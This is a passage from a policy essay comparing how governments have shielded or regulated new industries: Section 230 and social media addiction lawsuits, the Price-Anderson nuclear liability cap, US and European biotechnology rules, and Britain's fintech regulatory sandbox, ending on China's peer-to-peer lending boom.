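Congress first directly narrowed platforms' immunity in 2018, after the Backpage case. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) opened platforms to state prosecutions and federal civil suits over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a site to promote prostitution. Federal agents had seized Backpage under older laws five days before the president signed FOSTA. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new charge only once, and that the market had moved to sites abroad, which made evidence harder to gather. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had closed its American personals section because it could not accept the risk. Defenders of the immunity had predicted excessive removal, and in this case it happened, with little gain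 in prosecutions.

Lawyers had more success when they sued over the design of the product instead of users' posts. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's maker over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a speeding car while one of them was using the filter. The parents' claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

Thousands of plaintiffs then made similar claims about Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms, alleging that their designs addicted children. It is hard to separate a platform's design from its content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Massachusetts courts that without users' posts "no one would use" Instagram, let alone become addicted to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Legal Shield Meets Pivotal Test in Teen Addiction Case*. That is true, but by that reasoning nearly every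 feature would count as content. Courts in the western states instead ask whether the duty in question would require the company to monitor users' posts.

Judges still disagree about how far Section 230 protects platforms from claims over their design. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the main group of cases, let claims about weak parental controls and age checks proceed in 2023. She held that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have set default time limits or blocked use at night, because such limits would make them publish less. In April 2026 the top court of Massachusetts ruled unanimously that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the state's suit over addictive design, the first such ruling by a state's highest court (CP24, 2026).

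On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had harmed children in violation of state law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design and awarded a young woman about $6 million (Ortutay, 2026). Meta asked the judge to throw out the Los Angeles verdict, citing Section 230.

In August the federal appeals court for the western states weakened platforms' protection from the burden of fighting lawsuits. It held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial, so a company that loses on it early must usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. The thin legislative record of 1996 affected the decision. Meta relied on the sentence about causes of action that the committee had added. The judges replied that the committee had described its changes as minor,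 and that it would be surprising if those changes had included something so important. Kosseff, quoted by Masnick and Beadon, accuses the court of misrepresenting the history. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a commentary for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Meta can afford long lawsuits and most services that host speech cannot.

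Meta settled with 47 states and several territories on 26 August, in the second week of a trial before Gonzalez Rogers. Under the terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor checks compliance. The judge had held that the states could not sue for time limits, but they obtained them by agreement. The terms also address competition between platforms. If rivals accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block gets longer. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if the rivals join, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum payment averages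 about 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion each year.

Section 230 still protects platforms against claims about content. In May 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that protected X, formerly Twitter, from federal claims and some product claims over child sexual abuse material on its platform, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). Meta has asked the Court to overturn state rulings on addictive design in Massachusetts, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026), and in Nevada.

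Legislators have added duties for platforms alongside the liability shield. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires American platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act, which gives victims no right to sue the platform. For this one harm, Congress has adopted a rule close to the one Zeran wanted. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps the conditional shield of 2000 but requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

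American bills that go further have stalled between the chambers. The House passed a children's safety package in June 2026, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The chambers disagree over whether platforms should owe young users a duty of care. In October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the Kids Online Safety Act. Charles (2026) treats the act as a censorship bill in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham have proposed repealing Section 230 after a two-year delay. Objections to these bills are now more often about speech than growth.

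### The nuclear industry's capped shield

Congress had written a different liability shield for nuclear power four decades earlier. It opened the field to private companies in 1954, but electricity companies and reactor makers said they would not build without protection from the cost of a major accident. A government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Even after pooling their resources, insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage per reactor. The growth argument for the nuclear shield rested on the amount of insurance available, which anyone could check.

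The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Its stated purposes were to protect the public and to encourage the industry. To get a licence, the operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, and the government promised to cover up to $500 million more. The agency that granted the licences also had a duty to promote nuclear power, which weakened the safety oversight that came with the liability cap.

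Congress passed the nuclear liability law for a ten-year term, so it had to review the law to extend it, and it changed the terms each time. In 1966 it made operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove fault. In 1975 it began to replace the government's money with a fund that all reactor owners must pay into after an accident at any plant. That fund and the operator's own insurance would now provide about $16 billion. The latest extension, in 2024, runs for forty years, so Congress has largely given up the advantage of regular review.

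In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the liability cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. The trial court had found that Duke Power would probably not have finished its two plants without the cap. That is stronger evidence than anyone has produced for Section 230, but it doesn't show whether the country was better off with the plants.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the scheme's insurers paid evacuated families within days and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. A worse accident would exhaust the fund. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, many times what the American fund holds. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the fund runs out, but has not said how much or who would pay.

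Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims of a nuclear accident know who must pay them and regulators still inspect operators. Some proposals for AI liability now copy that structure, but it would not transfer easily to websites. A reactor accident happens at a known place and a few firms are at fault, while harm online usually begins with another user and affects people in many places. The US Constitution would also bar the government from requiring websites to get a license before publishing. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would raise fewer constitutional problems, but Congress considered neither in 1996.

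## Relying on existing law: genetic engineering

Congress passed new statutes to protect nuclear power and the internet from lawsuits. For genetic engineering, the American government decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough, and it has kept to that decision for forty years, apart from a 2016 law on food labels. Relying on existing law is harder to notice than postponing a rule, because it doesn't change a deadline or repeal anything.

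### Asilomar and the bills that lapsed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The scientists doing the work were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, realised that moving a gene from a disease-causing virus into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, might create a new germ that could live in people. In 1973 a group of researchers wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about the technique, as the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* recounts. The next year Berg and others called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on how work could resume. They decided to match the precautions to the hazard,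 with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money, so other companies could choose whether to follow them. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the controls to everyone, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission to administer them. Kennedy dropped his bill in the autumn of 1977, and none of the others passed.

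Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills, with new evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and that transferred genes behaved much as researchers expected. Such evidence also led NIH to relax its guidelines many times over the next decade. Those who say it is too early to know what to regulate usually argue for waiting, but here the controls came first and loosened as people learned more.

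Fear of losing the industry to other countries played a secondary role. Opponents of the bills warned that strict laws would drive the work overseas. When a Harvard team went to a British military laboratory in 1978 to try to clone the human insulin gene, it did so to comply with the American guidelines, which required the highest level of containment for that experiment, and the British laboratory could provide it. The industry was also still small, since Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, had opened only in 1976.

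### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

By 1984 genetic engineering had become an industry, and companies were complaining of foreign rivals, high research costs and a confusing set of federal laws, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* (1986) described as "regulatory quicksand". In the spring of 1984 the Reagan White House formed a working group to decide whether genetic engineering needed its own law.

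The group's answer was the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), published in the Federal Register. The group wanted to protect health and the environment while keeping "sufficient regulatory flexibility to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry". The White House also said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986) that the United States led the world in biotechnology and that the framework would help American companies compete.

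The group also had reasons that did not depend on growth. Existing laws could protect the public sooner than a new one. Engineered products ranged from vaccines to pesticides, so a single statute would have overlapped with the work of several agencies. The group concluded that existing laws were adequate "for the most part", with extra requirements for some microbes.

Most of the work went to three agencies: the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which protects farms against pests and diseases; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which covers pesticides and chemicals; and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers food and medicines. Each had to fit genetically engineered organisms into categories Congress had written for other things.

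| Product | Lead agency | Category in the old law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microbe for industrial use | EPA | New chemical substance |
| Crop that makes its own insecticide | EPA | Pesticide |
| Crop containing DNA from a plant pest | USDA | Possible plant pest |
| New protein in food | FDA | Food additive, unless experts generally recognise it as safe |
| Farm animal (since 1993) | FDA | Veterinary drug |

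The principle behind this was product-based regulation, which is sensible if the risk lies in a product's properties. But the framework did not follow it strictly, since it singled out microbes that combined genes from different genera, a criterion based on how they were made.

Old legal categories also led to oddly light oversight of some products and oddly heavy oversight of others. In 2011 USDA decided it had no authority over a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because the company had used no DNA from a plant pest. Salmon engineered to grow faster spent more than twenty years under review as a veterinary drug before FDA approved them in 2015. Henry Miller, who once ran FDA's biotechnology office, and John Cohrssen, the lawyer for the 1984 working group, complain about the salmon review in an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. They say slow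 reviews pushed some researchers to Brazil and China. They blame later officials for abandoning the framework, though the salmon went through that review because FDA applied an old drug law to them.

Industry welcomed the framework in 1986. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued to stop it and called it a set of industry guidelines that the administration had rubber-stamped. David Kingsbury, who headed the working group, denied that industry had any direct input and said that many scientists thought the rules were too strict.

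### The Council on Competitiveness

In March 1989 President George H. W. Bush set up a Council on Competitiveness under his vice president, Dan Quayle. The Office of the Vice President's *The President's Council on Competitiveness Fact Sheet* (1992) lists the other members: the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, the attorney general, the budget director, the president's chief economic adviser and his chief of staff. None of them ran a health, farming or environmental agency. The council oversaw the White House review of agencies' rules, and from June 1990 it settled disputes that arose during the review.

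A biotechnology working group, which included EPA and other regulators, began work in January 1990. A year later the council published a report with fifteen recommendations. Ezzell, a trade reporter, wrote at the time that in the report the council told agencies to treat biotechnology products like any others and advised Congress to pass no new laws on them. Cohrssen, by then on the council's staff, told her that the council wrote the report because "concerns were coming in from the industry". The companies he described wanted clearer rules as well as lighter ones.

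How the council used its power is harder to establish. In 1992 Representative Ron Wyden asked the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) why EPA had still not issued its promised rule on engineered microbes. According to GAO's *Biotechnology Regulation* (1992), the auditors asked in February to interview one of the council's associate directors and to see a draft policy statement. Quayle's deputy counsel refused and sent them to the president's lawyers, who also refused. A written request in March was refused in April.

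GAO got most of the papers from other agencies and thought the rest would have made little difference. But it could not find out whether the council would accept EPA's draft rule. EPA had based the draft on a 1990 policy statement, which the White House replaced in February 1992 with a substantially different one. EPA officials told the auditors that the new version included most of EPA's comments, so the White House had not simply overruled the agency. EPA did not finish the rule until 1997, eleven years after the framework.

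### The food policy of 1992

American law doesn't require approval for a new food. In an interview for FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2006), James Maryanski, who coordinated the agency's work on food biotechnology, gives the example of kiwi fruit, which sellers put in the shops without approval when it first arrived. But a maker must prove a food additive safe before selling it, unless experts already generally recognise it as safe. So FDA had to decide whether an engineered tomato was a food or a food with an additive in it.

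In its policy, published on 29 May 1992, FDA presumed that an added gene was safe in itself, because DNA is in nearly everything people eat. Most added genes make a protein. If the protein was the same as one already in food, or very similar, FDA presumed that it was safe too. If it was very different, it counted as an additive and needed approval. Companies answered questions about toxins, allergens and nutrition themselves, using flowcharts that did not prescribe particular tests. FDA required no special label unless the food itself had changed in a way that mattered to consumers, such as by containing a new allergen.

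The policy's focus on the food rather than the technique led to the doctrine of "substantial equivalence", according to Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy*. The doctrine treats an engineered food like its ordinary counterpart if the two are essentially the same. Critics reply that a company has to decide which properties to compare, and could miss a change it did not think to look for.

Calgene, a small Californian company, asked FDA to examine its slow-ripening Flavr Savr tomato. The review took more than three years, and in 1994 outside advisers found no safety problem. One of them, a consumer representative, remarked on how much effort had gone into a safe tomato. FDA then adopted a shorter voluntary consultation, in which a company submits a summary of its data, often 50 to 100 pages, and FDA replies that it has no further questions. The reply is not an approval, and the published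 procedures (FDA 1996) bind neither FDA nor the company.

As far as the agency knew in 2006, every company that had deliberately put an engineered crop on the American market had consulted it first. The policy's questions also led to the discovery of at least one hazard. A company had put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed, found that people with nut allergies reacted to the new protein, and dropped the product.

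Some FDA scientists had wanted stricter oversight. Gerald Guest, who directed the agency's veterinary centre, saw "ample scientific justification" for requiring tests and a government review of each food, according to a *New York Times* passage reprinted by HuffPost. Maryanski says that the agency weighed these objections and that everybody was comfortable with the final text. Opponents used the scientists' memos when they sued, but FDA won.

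Quayle announced the policy on 26 May 1992 as part of a programme of regulatory relief. USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992) reported that most cases would need no testing or labelling and that Quayle promised healthier, cheaper food. He also argued from competitiveness, saying that the United States led the world in biotechnology and that the government wanted to "keep it that way". The quotation appears in *U.S. GMO Policy is Legacy of Vice President Dan Quayle*, an excerpt from a book by Ruskin, a campaigner against the industry.

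*Another rejection of Quayle* (Herbst, 1993) reports that in April 1993, with Quayle out of office, FDA Commissioner David Kessler assured Congress that the policy did not carry the council's legacy. He had a point, since FDA had announced as early as 1984 that it would treat engineered products no differently from others, and Miller said in 1991 that the council's report endorsed what the agency was already doing. So the council probably did not invent the policy, though it may have hurried it and certainly took the credit. But the White House made the original choice to rely on existing law, and one of its recorded reasons was to help a young industry. Maryanski called that choice "a political decision" in an interview that Ruskin quotes.

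In 1992, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, made a different growth argument in *Food Safety Issues and Policy Options*. It warned that American companies would fall behind if agencies kept delaying their rules. One of the report's options was to make companies notify FDA of every new engineered crop and submit the safety data they already had. The office thought this might seem unnecessary in the short run but could be needed to win public acceptance.

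### StarLink and the notice that stayed voluntary

StarLink maize carried a bacterial gene for an insecticidal protein called Cry9C. The protein broke down slowly in digestion and survived heat, as many food allergens do. In 1998 EPA therefore approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for people. Such split approvals were common for chemical pesticides, because a farmer can spray one field and not another. But maize pollinates neighbouring fields, and grain merchants mix the harvests of many farms. Maryanski recalls that FDA doubted the company could keep StarLink out of food, but the decision belonged to EPA.

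In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink DNA in taco shells. According to *StarLink Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001), a report for Congress, FDA recalled more than 300 maize products, and the maker, Aventis, withdrew StarLink and agreed to buy back that year's crop, at an early estimate of $60 million to $100 million. Japan, which bought 30 per cent of American maize exports, did not allow StarLink for any use, and its purchases fell. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a per cent of American maize land. CTAHR, the agriculture college of the University of Hawaii, estimates that the episode cut the value of the whole crop by about 7 per cent for at least a year.

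CDC, the federal public health agency, investigated illnesses reported by people who had eaten maize products and found no evidence that Cry9C had caused allergic reactions in the people it tested. StarLink was a failure of control and a commercial disaster but not, as far as anyone knows, a health disaster. It shows a drawback of stretching old law, since EPA applied a licence designed for chemicals to a living seed. The agencies have avoided split approvals for food crops ever since.

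The Clinton administration had announced plans to make consultation with FDA compulsory in May 2000, four months before the taco shells. BioCentury's *Abandoning a principle* (2000) reported that biotechnology and food companies supported the change because it would reassure the public at little cost to them and head off stricter bills in Congress. In January 2001 FDA proposed that companies notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. George W. Bush took office two days later, and the agency never made the rule final. Ruskin writes that notification became a requirement in 2001, but FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still describes the process as voluntary. Since industry had accepted compulsory notice, the rule's cost is a poor explanation for why it was never made final.

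The push for labels succeeded through Vermont, whose law requiring them on engineered food took effect on 1 July 2016. Food companies had long opposed such labels, but they disliked the prospect of different labels in each state even more. Ford had felt the same way about state bumper rules. Later that month President Obama signed a federal law that preempted state labelling rules and required USDA to write a national standard. Companies could comply with words, a symbol or a code for shoppers to scan. The federal law did not require anyone to test the food.

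### What the safety record supports

In 2016 a National Academies committee published the broadest review of engineered crops up to then and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were riskier to eat than other foods. It compared health trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them, and found no pattern suggesting harm. It also found no conclusive proof that the crops had caused environmental damage, though weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a serious problem for farmers.

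These findings favour the light approach, and the committee endorsed its central principle, that regulators should judge a new variety by its properties. But the committee wanted safety testing for any variety with novel features and possible hazards, which goes further than a voluntary consultation. It also did not find that the crops had noticeably sped up the long rise in American yields, so they brought less growth than their promoters had suggested.

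Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the committee's twenty members had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. The National Academies rejected the charge. The evidence was also limited because American food labels did not have to identify genetically engineered ingredients for twenty years, so researchers could not tell who had eaten them, and a comparison of whole populations can miss a small or slow effect. The comparison would probably still have revealed a large harm, but none appeared.

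### Europe after mad cow disease

Europeans were less hostile to genetically modified food at first than they later became. British shops sold paste made from a tomato very like Calgene's, labeled as genetically modified, and Maryanski recalls that shoppers preferred it. Then in March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. Officials were then much less credible when they said that modified food was safe. Maryanski also blames a dioxin scare, campaigns by Greenpeace and resentment of large American exporters for the change.

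Since 1990 the EU had regulated organisms according to how they were made, requiring approval before anyone released a genetically modified one. From the late 1990s its governments stopped approving new modified crops. The United States and other exporters complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Approvals had resumed by then, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, while the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

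The growth argument was partly right about genetically modified crops. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, so looser rules alone might not have kept the headquarters in Europe. Europeans also kept eating meat from animals raised on modified feed, so the restrictions on growing the crops did little to change their exposure.

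The EU has softened its position in response to gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that edited plants came under the full rules. The Commission proposed an exemption in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments agreed on one. It would exempt plants from most of the rules if they have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced, unless breeders designed them to tolerate weedkillers. Supporters made the competitiveness argument, but they also had a narrower technical case than their predecessors in the 1990s, because these plants resemble ones that breeders could already sell. England passed a similar law in 2023.

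### Asking Congress for a new law

USDA tried to create the same exemption without a new statute. In 2020 it exempted plants from review if conventional breeding could have produced their genetic changes. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down because USDA had not properly justified its exemptions. Courts had rejected the repeal of the airbag rule for the same kind of failing.

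The next year, a commission Congress had created on biotechnology and national security argued in *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* that the United States would lose its leadership without simpler rules. It reported that innovators were increasingly seeking approval abroad first or moving there, but did not say how many. It also pointed out that China had become the world's largest funder of agricultural research, while American spending had fallen by a third since its peak in 2002. Looser rules would not close that funding gap.

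The commission's evidence on delay is stronger. Agencies passed the developers of one kind of engineered mosquito back and forth for nearly ten years, while similar mosquitoes made without biotechnology won approval in five. Staffing is part of the problem, since FDA had nine people working on the safety of foods from engineered plants and microbes. USDA received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year between 1992 and 2022, then 43 in 2023.

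The commission wants regulators to exempt familiar products and concentrate on new ones, as promised in the 1986 framework, but it no longer thinks the old laws allow this. Judges no longer defer to agencies on unclear statutes, so an agency that stretches a law on pests or drugs to cover biotechnology could lose in court, even when it does so to lighten the rules. The commission therefore asked Congress to amend the laws on plants, food and chemicals, and to let regulators test new approval procedures in short trials.

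## Exempting firms for a trial period: financial technology

Financial regulators had been running short trials for almost a decade when the biotechnology commission asked for them. In November 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, published a plan for the first scheme of this kind, called a regulatory sandbox. It opened the sandbox in June 2016 to financial technology (fintech) firms, which use new software to move money, lend, insure or give advice.

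The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), written at the Treasury's request, made the competitiveness argument openly. It said that half of Europe's promising fintech start-ups were in Britain and that the country needed suitable rules to "remain Europe's leading FinTech Hub". It also estimated that regulatory uncertainty lengthens the time to reach the market by about a third, and reduces a product's lifetime revenue by 8 per cent and a firm's valuation by 15 per cent. Those figures came from research on medical devices and drug companies, so applying them to finance was a guess.

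### How a test worked

A firm applied with a plan, and officials checked five things. The product had to be genuinely new, be meant for the British financial market, and stand to benefit customers. The firm also had to need the sandbox and be ready to start.

Most of the firms admitted were start-ups without a licence, and selling regulated financial services in Britain without one is a crime. The FCA gave them a restricted authorisation that covered only the test, with conditions scaled to the test's size. Firms that already had a licence worried more about being punished later. The FCA could explain to them in writing how a rule applied, waive the rule, or promise not to take enforcement action over the test. That promise did not stop customers from suing, and the FCA kept the right to end the test.

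Waivers were the only tool that let a firm break a rule, but the FCA could not waive EU law, which then governed much of British finance. It could waive its own rules only if they were unduly burdensome or did not serve their purpose, and only if the waiver did not harm its wider objectives. Officials also considered freeing sandbox firms from authorisation altogether, but rejected the idea because EU law left little room for it. They noted that customers would lose access to the national compensation scheme and the FCA would lose its usual powers over the firms.

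Capital requirements mostly stayed in place as well. Some firms wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests but could not meet the entry requirements for insurers, so they had to sell policies backed by an established company.

The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* set a length of three to six months for tests and strictly limited their size. Ordinary customers were not to bear the risks. They could complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes, and could claim compensation if the firm failed, provided those schemes covered the product. Only sophisticated customers could agree to limit their claims.

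Officials added further protections to suit each test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives examples. One firm, which guaranteed to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend 95 per cent of its value interest-free, had to hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell. Another firm's software produced investment advice, but customers had to wait to act on it until they received a second message, sent after a qualified adviser had checked the advice. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. Some of the benefits were real, as one of these firms moved pounds to South Africa in under an hour, at rates at least 5 per cent better than the best alternative.

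Every firm needed an exit plan so that it could stop the test at any point with little harm to customers. At the end of the test, each firm wrote a report for the FCA. A firm with a restricted licence also had to apply to have the restrictions lifted before it could launch fully. One firm used its exit plan in the first year because too few customers had signed up.

### Results from the first year

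In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50, of which 41 had finished testing or were still testing by October 2017. The other nine never started, some because they could not find the partners they needed. In the first round, 75 per cent of firms completed their tests. About 90 per cent of those were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40 per cent had raised investment during or after the test.

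These percentages are based on a small number of firms. The FCA (2026) said in reply to a freedom of information request that the first round had 24 firms, so about 18 completed their tests and about seven of those raised money. The FCA had also chosen these firms for their promise, so some would probably have raised money anyway.

The tests also showed that the sandbox could not guarantee firms a bank account. Banks refused some firms, especially those working with digital currencies, partly for fear of money laundering. As a result, some firms could not run their tests as planned, and a firm without an account might not qualify for a licence.

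### Whether the sandbox helped firms raise money

The main study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), is largely by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. It covers deals in which fintech firms raised capital between 2014 and mid-2019. By then the FCA had accepted 118 firms into its sandbox in five rounds, and 56 of them were small enough and well enough documented for the main analysis. Because the firms entered at different times, the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with those that got in later. This reduces selection bias, since the FCA had picked both groups.

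After entering the sandbox, a firm raised about 15 per cent more capital, or about $700,000 on an average deal. Its chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from an average of six per cent to about nine. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox firms and 158 similar firms that never entered, gave nearly the same result.

The estimated change in firms' chance of raising money is more reliable than the estimated change in the amount they raised. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the estimated percentage change depend partly on the unit of currency. They report that other methods gave similar results. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years, so the sandbox may have helped firms raise money sooner rather than raise more in the long run.

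Small and young firms gained most, and firms gained less if their chief executive already had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that acceptance into the sandbox reassured investors about a firm's quality and that the FCA's advice saved the firm money. Another version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), also finds that sandbox firms survived longer and patented more.

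Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found less benefit for the firms themselves. They matched each sandbox firm with a similar start-up founded in the same year and industry, which gave 46 pairs with usable accounts and 38 with fundraising records. The sandbox firms had more staff and raised money more often than their matches, but they did not improve after entering the sandbox. On this evidence, the FCA was good at choosing firms, but its help did not measurably improve their performance. Samples this small could easily miss a moderate gain, and the two research teams also handled the firms' characteristics differently.

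Hellmann and colleagues found a benefit for other companies. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry about two quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. The researchers suggest that once the FCA has settled how a rule applies to one firm, that firm's rivals can rely on the same answer. The pattern is clear in only a few of the quarters they tested, and the FCA may have favoured industries that were already growing. Ojeda Plasencia (2023), a master's thesis, found no significant link across European countries between having a sandbox and the equity that fintech firms raised.

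None of this research measures whether customers lost money. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to judge the effect on consumers or on financial stability. The FCA reported that every test in the first year met its standard safeguards, but it published no count of complaints, losses or compensation. The trade publisher eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* describes a failure rate that is unremarkable for start-ups, and a collapse harms customers only if the exit plan fails. The studies also don't measure what regulators learned, although this was one of the scheme's purposes and its most careful critic considered it the best reason for having such a scheme.

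### Copies abroad and the race to the bottom

By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann and colleagues, and governments have since extended the idea to other fields, including AI. Many of the governments that copied the idea did so to attract business. In March 2018 Arizona became the first American state to open a sandbox.

The critic, American law professor Hilary Allen, argues in *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019) that the rules a sandbox relaxes are mostly those that protect customers or the stability of the financial system. Firms that want these rules loosened are always organised, but hardly anyone organises to defend them except just after a crisis. Fintech firms can also choose where to set up, so if one government loosens its rules to attract them, others may follow. A government that holds out may still find that foreign products harm its citizens or banks,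 and so may decide it might as well compete for the business too.

Allen thinks a sandbox can still be worth having if regulators learn enough about new technology to supervise it better everywhere. But competition weakens this benefit too, because a regulator that runs a sandbox to help its own industry has reason not to share what it learns with foreign regulators, who might pass it on to rival firms. In 2019 the FCA helped found the Global Financial Innovation Network, in which regulators share what they learn and coordinate tests across borders. Allen doubts the network will solve the problem, partly because it admits only regulators committed to supporting financial innovation.

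The best evidence for Allen's fear is a proposal made in December 2018 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal would have given firms two years of relief, including immunity from federal and state enforcement and from private lawsuits. Trade associations as well as single firms could have applied. Twenty-two state attorneys general objected that the bureau had no power to grant such relief, and warned of a "permanent get-out-of-jail-free card". The bureau adopted a version of the policy in 2019 and withdrew it in 2022, under a new director.

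Elsewhere the race was slower than the theory suggests. Only six firms had used Arizona's sandbox by mid-2019. Allen explains that a state can offer access only to its own residents, and that founders also care about where they live and whom they can hire. Some copies were stricter than the original. Hong Kong's admitted only licensed banks and their technology partners. Germany's financial regulator opposed sandboxes.

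It is also hard to tell whether the British sandbox attracted business. Cornelli and colleagues' figures show Britain's share of the world's fintech funding rising from under 15 per cent in 2010–14 to over 20 per cent in 2015–19, but the sandbox opened partway through the second period, and London was already a leading centre. Britain has lost its early lead, but the FCA still makes the competitiveness argument. Parliament has since told the regulator to support growth as well, and in its 2025 review, *Innovation Insights*, the FCA warns that Britain's standing "isn't guaranteed".

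### Entry as a privilege

Other critics object to regulators choosing which firms take part. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried that regulators who run a sandbox become gatekeepers and could slow innovation. A *Financial Times* article complained that sandboxes favour the start-ups that get in. The FCA says it does not pick winners, but if acceptance makes investors more willing to fund a firm, as Cornelli and colleagues concluded, the firms it turns away are at a disadvantage. It has also become harder to get in. The FCA accepted 168 of 578 applicants up to the end of 2022, and 14 of 142 in the year to March 2026, though it may not yet have decided some of the later applications.

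Defenders reply that a supervised test is safer than an unsupervised launch. In *Regulating Fintech in the EU*, Ringe and Ruof argue for a European sandbox because regulators must keep up with new services and understand their risks, and EU law, written for older problems, changes too slowly for them to do either. The reply is strongest where a firm could otherwise launch without supervision, as online lenders could in China. In Britain, most sandbox firms needed a licence, so they could not lawfully have done this. Their alternative was to get a full licence first, which would have been slower and more expensive but no less safe for customers.

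### Peer-to-peer lending in China

Peer-to-peer lending sites match savers with people and small firms that want to borrow. They met a need in China, where savers earned little at the banks and small firms struggled to borrow from them. In March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang promised in the government's annual work report to promote the healthy development of internet finance. No agency was responsible for the sites until July 2015, when joint guidelines from ten government bodies made the banking regulator responsible. The detailed rules took another year.

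China's peer-to-peer lending industry grew quickly in the meantime. Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) reports about 5,000 platforms at the peak, with more than $150 billion of loans from 50 million investors. Huang's *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China* reports that China's lending volume between 2013 and 2018 was larger than that of the rest of the world combined.

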